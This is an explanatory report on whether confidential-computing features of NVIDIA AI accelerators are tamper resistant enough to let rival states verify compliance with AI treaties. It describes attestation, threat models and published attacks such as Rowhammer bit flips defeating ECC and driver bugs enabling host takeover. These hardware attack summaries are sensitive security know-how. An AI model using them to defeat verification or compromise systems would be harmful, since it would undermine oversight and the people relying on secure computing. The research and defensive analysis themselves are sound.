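# Why trusted execution environments on AI accelerators are not yet tamper resistant enough for international agreements

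## What a trusted execution environment promises and what a treaty would ask of it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected mode of a processor, meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering a computation. The processor also produces a signed report of the software it loaded, which a remote user can check before sending any data. Chip makers developed TEEs largely for cloud computing, where a company runs its software on someone else's machines, and they sell them as confidential computing. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, brought TEEs to its data-centre chips with the H100 in 2023.

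Researchers in AI governance have proposed that two states that agree to limit what they do with AI could also use those reports to check on each other. Each state would then rely on chips that the other owns, houses and can take apart.

Political demand for some such check is recent. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the matter. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council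 that states need common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

Talks between the United States and China have not got that far. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a plan for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security, which would not require either country to open its data centres to inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. As in arms control, a state that limits itself while its rival cheats ends up worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,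 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse limits altogether unless they can check compliance.

### A claim that one state would have to prove

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed that certain data centres may run approved AI models but may not train new ones. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Inference is using a finished model to answer requests. State A declares that one of its data centres, with 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), is used only for inference on one approved model. B cannot check this declaration by looking at the hardware because, as MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods points out, most chips that can run a model can also train one.

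*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) divides much the same problem, between a company and an auditor, into three parts. The declarations must be accurate, so that A has not named a false model or overstated how much computing a job used. The declared work must follow the rules. The declarations must also be complete, with little or no computing done outside them.

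A could prove all this by letting B's inspectors read everything, but it will not do that, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the users' requests may include company or military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make the state less secure. In the paper's terms, A is the prover, whose computing is under scrutiny, and B is the verifier, which wants evidence about it. B may also have secrets, such as tests it wants to run on A's model without letting A prepare for them.

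*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains why trusted execution environments (TEEs) appeal to states that want to test each other's models. A TEE would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would have access to the other's sensitive data. Harack and colleagues treat confidential computing as one of two technical routes to checking what happens inside a data centre, the other being monitoring hardware in the network. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort.

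### From processor to signed report

A server in A's data centre contains two kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) runs general software and receives the users' requests. The GPU performs the same few operations on many numbers at once, which suits the arithmetic of AI models. Each has a small, fast memory on its own chip and a much larger one on separate chips, so data constantly travels between chips over connections that somebody with access to the machine could reach.

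Software runs on the server in layers. When the power comes on, the CPU runs a short program that its maker fixed permanently in the chip. That program starts the firmware, the low-level software that gets the hardware working, which then starts the operating system. In most cloud data centres, another layer, the hypervisor, divides the machine into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and applications. The hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can normally read all of it. A controls the hypervisor in this data centre, so A can normally read that memory too.

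In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the CPU encrypts memory with a key that no software can read, so the hypervisor can still allocate the memory but can read only encrypted data. Gloria Z notes that the hypervisor can still observe which parts of memory the program accesses and when. For AI work, the protection must also cover the GPU, which has its own memory that the CPU does not manage.

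B cannot learn from encryption alone which program is running. For that, TEEs also use hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Chip makers sign certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to one of their genuine chips.

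The secret key of the chip itself sits in the root of trust, the part of the chip on which every later security check depends. Nothing on the machine checks the root of trust; it either works as its maker intended or it does not. Two procedures build on it when the machine starts. Under secure boot, each stage of the software runs only if its digital signature is valid, which keeps unapproved firmware out. Measurement keeps nothing out and only makes a record. The machine computes a hash of each stage before running it and folds the result into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

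R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(stage))

Here H is the hash function, R is the content of the register, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on the one before it, so the final value reflects every stage and the order in which they ran. A doctored stage that gains control later cannot remove its own trace from the register.

Attestation delivers this record to B. State B sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip combines the nonce with its measurements in a report and signs the report with a key that the chip's maker has certified. B checks the signature and the certificate, and checks the nonce to make sure that A has not resent an old report. Then it compares the measurements with the values it expects.

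A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless, so A and B would both have to review the inference program's source code before agreeing on those expected values. B would also need assurance that the running file was built from that source. Ideally, each side would build the program independently and get an identical file. The agreed program might contain no training code, load only weights whose hash matches that of the approved model, and log every job. B would then receive hashes, signatures and log entries, while the weights and users' requests stayed inside the protected machine.

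The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for this proof to hold. In A's data centre, it includes the CPU and GPU, their firmware, the operating system inside the CVM and the inference program. The technology's main achievement is to keep the hypervisor out of the TCB, so the proof should still hold whichever hypervisor A runs. But B must check or trust everything inside the TCB, including chips that A physically controls.

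### The cloud customer's adversary and the treaty's

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect against fairly modest opponents, such as an administrator who looks at data without permission, an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, or an operator that cuts corners to save money. Contracts, the law and the operator's reputation already limit most of these risks, and the TEE adds a technical barrier. Gloria Z explains that the original designs focused on software attacks. A rogue employee with physical access might do more, but locked cages and security cameras deter him, and the operator has its own reasons to maintain them.

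If the operator is state A, most of these restraints disappear. A owns the cages and cameras and employs the guards. It can buy machines identical to the ones under inspection and practise on them in secret, ruining as many as necessary, until it finds an attack that leaves no obvious sign. It has intelligence services and a budget that no dishonest administrator could match. If the chip's maker is based in A, the state may be able to compel or persuade the maker to help. The reward for cheating is a lead in a technology that both sides considered dangerous enough to restrict.

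MIRI argues that some of the same tools would be overkill for domestic regulation, since companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat well-resourced states as the main threat, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against them. Harack and colleagues, citing earlier work on the theft of AI models, write that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable adversaries.

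The verifier is also a threat, which has no close parallel in the cloud, where a customer who checks an attestation report rarely wants to steal from the data centre. State B may very much want A's weights, and verification gives it a reason to ask for software on A's machines, a steady flow of data out of them, and perhaps visits to the building. Harack and colleagues observe that such data flows have to be fairly continuous to be credible, and that they open new avenues for attack. Because A has to fear the verification procedure, B has to worry that A will use that fear as an excuse to keep the procedure weak.

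A cloud customer can treat the chip's maker as a neutral third party with a commercial interest in keeping operators honest, but rival states may have no neutral maker of leading AI chips to rely on. If B verifies a data centre that uses chips from a company under A's jurisdiction, the signature on each report depends on a key that A's own industry issued. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of relying on features inside the chip.

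People disagree about how much the commercial market will do to close this gap. Gloria Z is mostly optimistic and considers the security flaws numerous but fixable. Companies already sell private AI services built on CVMs. They need auditable software and sound hardware to sell these services, and a treaty could reuse much of that work. But Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little from making its product robust against extreme adversaries. A treaty would need protection against a state with physical access to the machine, which is the protection ordinary customers have the least reason to pay for.

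### Six conditions for relying on the reports

B wants to conclude from a set of valid reports that A's data centre only runs inference on the approved model. A wants to allow this without losing its secrets. The argument works only if six conditions all hold at once.

1. **No other software can read or alter the protected work.** This protects both sides. B needs to know that A's hypervisor cannot swap the model after the machine has signed its report. A needs to know that an intruder, or checking software that B supplied, cannot read the weights from elsewhere on the same machine.

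2. **Holding the machine does not give access to its memory.** A's engineers can attach equipment to the connections between a processor and its memory. If they can read what passes, they may obtain the keys that make reports believable, and if they can change it, they may be able to change the work itself. Gloria Z regards such attacks as relatively easy pickings for a state. In A's own data centre the condition protects the verifier. It would protect the prover as well if A's model had to run in a building that the two states shared, which is part of the scheme of Harack and colleagues.

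3. **Opening the machine or chip fails or leaves a trace.** A might go past the connections and into the casing, the circuit board or the silicon. B could accept a device that defeats the attempt, or one that shows an inspector afterwards that somebody made it. MIRI notes that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's secret key. This condition, too, mainly protects the verifier for as long as only A can touch the machines.

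4. **The signed report concerns this machine and this work, now.** A perfectly genuine signature can mislead if the report comes from a different machine, or describes the software at start-up and not what ran an hour later. B is the obvious victim. But A may depend on reports as well, because a careful owner releases the key that decrypts its weights only to a machine whose report it has checked. The condition therefore protects both.

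5. **The keys and silicon are what the maker says, and the maker does not serve one side.** Whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a report of any measurements without having the chip at all, as Gloria Z stresses. Inspection offers limited help, because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might do so would destroy it. A maker loyal to A could help A to forge reports. One loyal to B could build in a hidden way to copy A's weights. Both sides need this condition.

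6. **No significant computing lies outside the reports.** The hypervisor could start a second CVM on the same machine, with a different program and no monitoring, and the report from the first would remain true in every detail. A could also leave some GPUs out of the declaration, or keep them in another building. Only the verifier needs protection here. What counts as significant depends on how much computing a forbidden training run would take.

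None of the six protects only the prover, so the risks are uneven. A has other ways to guard its weights in its own building, most simply by keeping B's software and inspectors out, but B has little to rely on except the reports. If the TEE fails, the verifier will therefore usually bear the loss, and may not find out. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state would be the prover for its own chips and the verifier for its rival's.

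## How confidential computing works on an AI accelerator

A CVM on its own protects only the part of an AI workload that runs on the CPU. In State A's data centre, the weights would have to move from the CVM's encrypted memory to a GPU that the host's administrators can configure and read. Academic researchers tried to extend this protection to GPUs before NVIDIA did. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the part of the GPU that processes commands. Its designers could only emulate those changes, because outsiders cannot alter NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA later built a TEE into Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100.

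NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but no full specification, and most of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's design by recording what passes between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with the patents. Much of what outsiders know about the internal workings comes from this reconstruction, and some of it remains inference.

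### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

NVIDIA introduced the protected mode for GPUs that the hypervisor assigns to a CVM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). TDX and SEV are Intel's and AMD's technologies for running CVMs.

The GPU depends on the CVM, which holds A's inference program, the weights and the users' requests before any of them reach the GPU. The CVM also holds one end of every encrypted channel to the GPU and contains NVIDIA's driver, the software that configures the GPU and gives it work. The GPU's attestation report covers only its own firmware and settings, so evidence about which inference program is running has to come from the CPU side.

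Someone who breaks into the CVM can therefore control the GPU's work without attacking the GPU. This attack is realistic, since Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, according to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). This option lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by a cloud provider or another company. NVIDIA says the developers operate and verify the environment themselves, which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. That suits a company that rents its machines, but State A would be both the provider and the operator, so separating the two roles would give State B little assurance.

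### Starting the GPU and agreeing on keys

An H100 has thousands of arithmetic cores and several small processors that run the chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU and manages its resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) does jobs specific to confidential computing, such as checking signed commands and erasing memory. Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU and have their own encryption circuits.

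Public accounts conflict on which processor handles attestation. According to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's own conference, the FSP does, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. But the discrepancy shows that a verifier could learn little from the published documents.

An administrator turns on the protected mode by changing a setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then starts in stages:

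1. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's permanent boot code checks it too.
2. The driver in the CVM places the GSP's firmware in ordinary, unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies in the first piece of that firmware and verifies NVIDIA's signature before letting it run.
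4. This first piece loads the GSP's main firmware, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer whose forum post Gu and colleagues cite. They could not observe this step, which takes place entirely inside the chip.

This secure boot keeps out firmware that A has written itself. However, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, points out that secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not since revoked it. A verifier needs attestation to find out which version is running.

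The driver and the GPU must also agree on encryption keys, although the host can observe everything that passes between them. They do so through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. It uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the textbook form, the driver chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the GPU chooses a secret number b and sends gᵇ, and both compute the same value:

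(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The arithmetic uses a mathematical group in which computing a from gᵃ is infeasible, so an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot compute the shared secret.

On an H100, the two sides derive 44 session keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, each of which has separate keys for each direction of travel and for system software and user programs (8 × 2 × 2). Resetting the GPU destroys the keys.

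### Keeping the host out

A GPU has to hold its data unencrypted while it computes, so NVIDIA sets aside most of the GPU's memory (90% in one example from the 2025 preprint) as a compute protected region. Hardware blocks the CPU and other devices from reading or writing it directly. Once an arithmetic engine has used the region, attempting to access memory outside it causes a fault. A copy engine moves data in and out, encrypting outgoing data and decrypting and checking incoming data. The H100 protects the region only with these access controls and does not encrypt the memory itself.

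The host could also interfere through the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that software uses to operate the chip. In protected mode, a firewall hides most of them. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million fields in the H100's register window, with protected mode off and then on. With protected mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned values and 80.25% returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, returned values.

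The scan is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything from the host, but weaker evidence that it prevents tampering, because the scan did not try to change any registers. The host needs some access to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not documented what the 1,042 fields do. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain why these fields remain exposed.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's protected mode also disables the chip's debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It turns off the performance counters because they could serve as a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals something about a computation. Developers can choose a mode that keeps the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

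The GPU now cannot access the CVM's memory, and the CPU cannot access the GPU's protected region. Data passes between the CVM and the GPU through a staging buffer in shared memory that the host can read. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer. To load a model, software in the CVM encrypts the weights and puts them in the buffer. A copy engine then fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the protected region.

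The cipher, AES-GCM, takes a key K, an initialisation vector IV and the data P, and produces encrypted data C and a tag T:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, P)

If someone changes C, the receiver computes a different tag and rejects the message. The IV changes with every message, so identical data looks different each time. The sender and receiver each keep their own count, so an old message sent again also fails the check.

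Users must replace the key before the IVs run out. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed key replacement as unavailable in the mode that joins several Hopper GPUs and on Blackwell, the next generation. To get new keys in the Hopper mode, users had to shut down and relaunch the CVM.

### The GPU's attestation report

NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. When the chip starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. Altering the firmware would therefore change the attestation key.

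A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, an NVIDIA authority signs the certificate for the device, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. The checking program uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

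The report has room for 64 measurements, each a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and lists the driver and firmware versions. The checking program downloads files signed by NVIDIA that contain the expected hashes for those versions, and compares them with the report. NVIDIA runs the services that provide these files and check the certificates, and also offers to do the whole verification remotely. State B could do the comparison itself, but the expected hashes and the root keys would still come from NVIDIA.

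The GPU accepts no work until it is marked as ready. The attestation software normally does this after a successful check, but NVIDIA notes that users can also do it by hand. State A would be the user, so a working GPU doesn't prove that anyone has checked it. State B would have to obtain the attestation report and verify it independently. That report identifies the chip but not the machine that holds it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up.

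### What the outside analysis found

Gu and colleagues then tested whether the traffic between the CVM and the GPU is protected. They used a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to each CVM they tested. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what happened, and intercepted calls from the closed parts to other software. They conclude in their conference slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it."

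They identified six paths by which data crosses between CVM and GPU:

| Path | What they found | Threat to secrets | Threat to integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents, but plaintext metadata | Confirmed leak about activity, not contents | Possible: the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Large transfers take visibly longer | Potential leak of transfer size or activity | None observed |
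| Reports of memory errors | A visible pointer moves with each new error | Low, because errors are rare | None observed |
| Shared management of CPU and GPU memory | Unprotected queue and completion signals in one set-up channel | Leak of queue information | Possible but limited, because SEC2 checks signed commands |
| Commands to erase memory | Readable commands and unprotected completion signals | Leak about when erasure happens | The host could falsify the signals, but not the commands |
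| User programs and data | Closed software prevented an assessment | Unknown | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues logged the management command traffic and decoded it with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The contents were encrypted, but the headers and queue positions were readable, and the headers were sometimes enough to infer the command type. Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 memory transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host could learn something about the workload from this, but they did not recover any weights, prompts or keys.

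These leaks are a privacy problem for a cloud customer. In A's own data centre, A would mostly learn about its own work from them. They would matter more if B had loaded confidential tests onto the machine, or if A's model ran in a building that both states could enter.

State B should worry more about integrity. The most serious finding for B is that the host might reorder, repeat or omit management commands after the GPU has passed attestation. Gu and colleagues judge that this "may partially undermine execution integrity," but they did not show that it could change a model's output or turn an inference job into a training job. SEC2 rejects commands without a valid signature in the set-up channel, which limits what an attacker could do by redirecting that channel.

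SEC2 uses the unprotected completion signals to notify the driver that it has finished a task, such as erasing memory. A false signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean before it has been erased, although Gu and colleagues do not report recovering any data that way. They recommend encrypting the metadata and making timing less revealing, and they reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

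The sixth path matters most to a treaty and is the least understood. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, uses it to carry the model weights, the program code and the instructions to run it. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA obtain session keys, which suggests that it encrypts this traffic, but the crucial steps happen in closed-source software, so they label their account of how CUDA protects the data as speculation. B could not settle the question from public material either, and might have to ask NVIDIA for the source code.

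### What NVIDIA leaves out

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's design covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks," but it does not promise protection against everyone with physical access to the machine. One basic physical attack uses an interposer, a device placed between two components to observe or alter their traffic. NVIDIA aims to prevent interposers from leaking data from the connection between CPU and GPU or from the CPU's memory. For the memory, it relies on the CPU makers' encryption, which researchers have repeatedly attacked.

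The same white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope without defining them. In a 2025 preprint, Gu and colleagues exclude attackers who open the chip's package to probe its internal connections or memory. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because modern GPUs pack many layers of dense wiring under protective material, and they say this is why the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package.

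The exclusion makes commercial sense because a dishonest cloud employee is unlikely to have the equipment and would have to explain the ruined GPU. For a state with spare GPUs, a high failure rate makes the attack more expensive but does not rule it out. This does not prove that a state could succeed, but if B relied on the package to keep A out, B would be relying on protection that NVIDIA does not claim to provide.

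NVIDIA also excludes attacks on availability. The host can always cut the power, disconnect the network or stop the CVM. A cloud customer would complain or switch providers. For B, a missing report could result from a broken power supply or a hidden training run, and B cannot tell which from the GPU. An agreement would need rules on how many reports may go missing and what A must do when this happens.

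### How many GPUs one protected system can include

When NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on Hopper in 2023, it protected only one GPU at a time, and some papers on AI governance still say that it does. This was a severe limit because large models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen 3.5, which NVIDIA used in its 2026 tests, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would almost fill five 80-gigabyte H100s.

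By August 2025 the limit no longer applied to Hopper. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode called Protected PCIe that assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to a single CVM. It encrypts traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between CPU and GPU, but not over NVLink, the fast connection that GPUs use among themselves. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. State A would have physical access to the NVLink connections, and Gu and colleagues warn that someone who can intercept them may be able to read or alter the data.

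On Blackwell, NVIDIA added hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software came later. In August 2025, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur said NVIDIA already supported protection for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed a limit of one GPU per CVM, which they described as temporary. The release notes are more reliable because they describe a specific version of the software.

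In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a company representative promised NVLink encryption for a later release. A user then confirmed that systems with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs worked with version 590 of the driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA said that its B200 and B300 servers support up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Its list of supported platforms also includes the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

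Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected system to a whole rack. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that NVIDIA's newly announced Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack as a "unified security domain" and lists Rubin among its supported platforms. These product announcements are weaker evidence that customers can already use the full design than release notes or an outside test would be.

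In the example of 10,000 GPUs, B would have to check 10,000 CVMs if each could include only one GPU. With eight GPUs per CVM, B would have to check 1,250, and with racks of 72, about 139 protected systems. Larger systems leave B fewer environments to check, but one successful attack could affect more computing.

Some limits remained after NVIDIA solved the one-GPU problem. In August 2025 the protected modes did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly and speeds up work across many servers. NVIDIA also did not yet support a direct encrypted connection between CPU and GPU, which would let the GPU reach the CVM's memory without a staging buffer and so remove some opportunities to leave data exposed. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the staging buffer with version 590 of the driver. Linux, the operating system that most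 servers use, gained initial support for the direct connection in February 2026.

### What the protection costs

In July 2026, NVIDIA published measurements from an Intel-based B300 server running Qwen 3.5. The tests ran the same inference work with confidential computing on and off, at seven levels of demand from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential computing reduced output per second by 2.0% to 7.5% with inputs of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and by 1.0% to 3.6% with inputs of 8,192 tokens.

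NVIDIA advertises performance of up to 98% of an unprotected system, but only two of the fourteen comparisons reached that level, and the average loss was just under 4%. If the result held across A's 10,000 GPUs, A would lose roughly the output of 400 of them. The loss comes mainly from encrypting each instruction that starts a piece of work, which slows small pieces more than large ones. Slower transfers between CPU and GPU also contribute.

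NVIDIA ran these tests itself, on one model, using software its engineers had helped to tune. The tests did not cover training or work across several servers. NVIDIA also measured the delay before the first token of an answer but omitted those figures from its results table. Even so, a slowdown of a few per cent would be a small sacrifice for verifying an agreement, and speed no longer looks like a strong reason to reject TEEs for inference.

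### Accelerators from other makers

A state may not use NVIDIA chips for all of its AI work. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by an individual, elsiejang1, and not a statement from Google. The post also notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them.

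AMD makes both CPUs and AI accelerators, but its documented role in NVIDIA's system is on the CPU side. Its SEV-TIO technology is meant to let a CVM verify a device and then give it access to the CVM's private memory. This CPU feature does not show that AMD's own accelerators have a TEE. Huawei's Ascend chips would be especially important in an agreement that included China, and B could not assume that they share NVIDIA's protections or weaknesses. For each maker's chips, the two states would need a published design, a clear list of excluded attacks, and independent tests at least as thorough as those on the H100.

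## Isolation from other software

A protected computation is isolated if software outside it can neither read nor alter it. Isolation can fail in three ways. A memory disturbance electrically changes stored data without a write to protected memory. A bug in a driver or firmware lets an attacker do things the designers meant to prevent. A side channel leaks information through effects such as delays.

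Researchers have demonstrated all three on NVIDIA hardware, but they ran most of the attacks with confidential computing off, often on GPUs that do not support it. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the underlying hardware and software than about confidential computing itself.

### Changing data without writing to it

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. Rapidly reading one row many times can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run a program on the GPU may be able to use this to change data that the program has no permission to access.

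*GPUHammer* (2025), from a group at the University of Toronto, demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, over a decade after it became a known problem in CPU memory. The attack flipped up to eight bits across four memory banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. These few flips were enough to ruin an AI model's accuracy. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits alongside the data. On these cards, ECC can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but it may mistake three flips for one and change the wrong bit.

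In *GPUBreach*, the same group (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did more damage with the flips by altering the tables that determine which memory a program may use. This gave them access to all of the A6000's memory. They recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in a library of GPU code, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The models' weights stayed intact, so a verifier who checked only their hash would not have detected the change. Running times changed by less than 7%. But ECC was off throughout, and turning it on would have stopped the attack.

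Lin, Qu and colleagues overcame that defence in *GPUThor* (August 2026). With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, up to 23,500 times the rate of the original attack. With ECC on, across four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected.

An ordinary program could use that one silent error to take full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also usable, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and gaining unrestricted access to memory then took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works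 with ECC enabled on all four cards. The paper demonstrates it only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which pools computing for research institutions, summarised the advice for its members as combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, watching for memory errors, and using data-centre products where more assurance is needed. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

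Some evidence supports the advice about data-centre products. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips on the card. Most data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The GPUHammer website reports no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, and Lin, Qu and colleagues found none on an A30 with an older version of HBM.

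However, these failed attempts covered only two GPU models and used techniques developed for a different kind of memory. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice indicates that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Lin, Qu and colleagues add that data-centre GPUs since the A100 still use the same class of ECC. If an attacker flipped three bits in the same block, the error could go unnoticed on those GPUs too.

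None of the four workstation cards has a confidential computing mode. On an H100, that mode would make the attack harder to start, because NVIDIA assigns the GPU to one CVM and the hammering program would have to run inside it. State A would have to hide the program in software that State B had reviewed. Once the program was running, the mode would do little to stop a bit flip, since the H100 does not encrypt its memory and relies on access controls that Rowhammer bypasses.

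The CPU's memory may be easier to reach. A's hypervisor can run programs that use the same memory chips as the CVM, and Lin, Qu and colleagues cite several Rowhammer attacks on error-corrected CPU memory. They did not test whether such an attack could alter a CVM's encrypted memory in a way useful to the attacker.

### Bugs in drivers and firmware

Lin, Yan and colleagues needed bugs in NVIDIA's driver as well as Rowhammer to get from the GPU to the host. They read the driver's code and found dozens of places where it uses values written by the GPU without checking them. One of these values sets how much data the driver copies. If it is too large, the driver copies past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever comes next. They used this bug to take control of the host with the IOMMU on.

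The bug does not depend on the GPU model. It was present in driver versions from 545 to 580, and the attack also worked on a laptop GPU and an L4 server GPU when Lin, Yan and colleagues simulated the bit flips. They reported it to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

Taking over the host is nearly the worst possible outcome for a cloud company, but in the treaty case State A already owns the host. A instead needs a way to get from the host into the CVM or the protected GPU, which this experiment did not provide. The paper lists the attack's status with confidential computing on as "Unknown."

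B has a reason to worry about the driver. In protected mode, the driver runs inside the CVM but exchanges messages with the GPU through memory that a hostile host controls. Encryption should expose a forged message, but the driver's developers evidently did not write all of it with a hostile sender in mind. Lin, Yan and colleagues recommend that the driver check every value from the GPU before using it.

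More ordinary bugs turn up regularly. NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin included CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in which the driver keeps using memory after releasing it, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. NVIDIA credits an outside researcher with reporting it, and credits outsiders with reporting more than a dozen other flaws from 2026 across its products. If independent researchers can find these bugs, an intelligence service can too, and it has no reason to report them.

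Only someone who can already run software on the machine can exploit CVE-2026-24187, a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU display driver. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company that runs GPUs on a closed network for a financial customer asked NVIDIA whether it still needed to install the patch. A closed network would not protect two rival states from each other if both ran software on the same machine. If state B's checking software ran in the same confidential virtual machine (CVM) as state A's model, a driver bug might let that software reach the model's weights.

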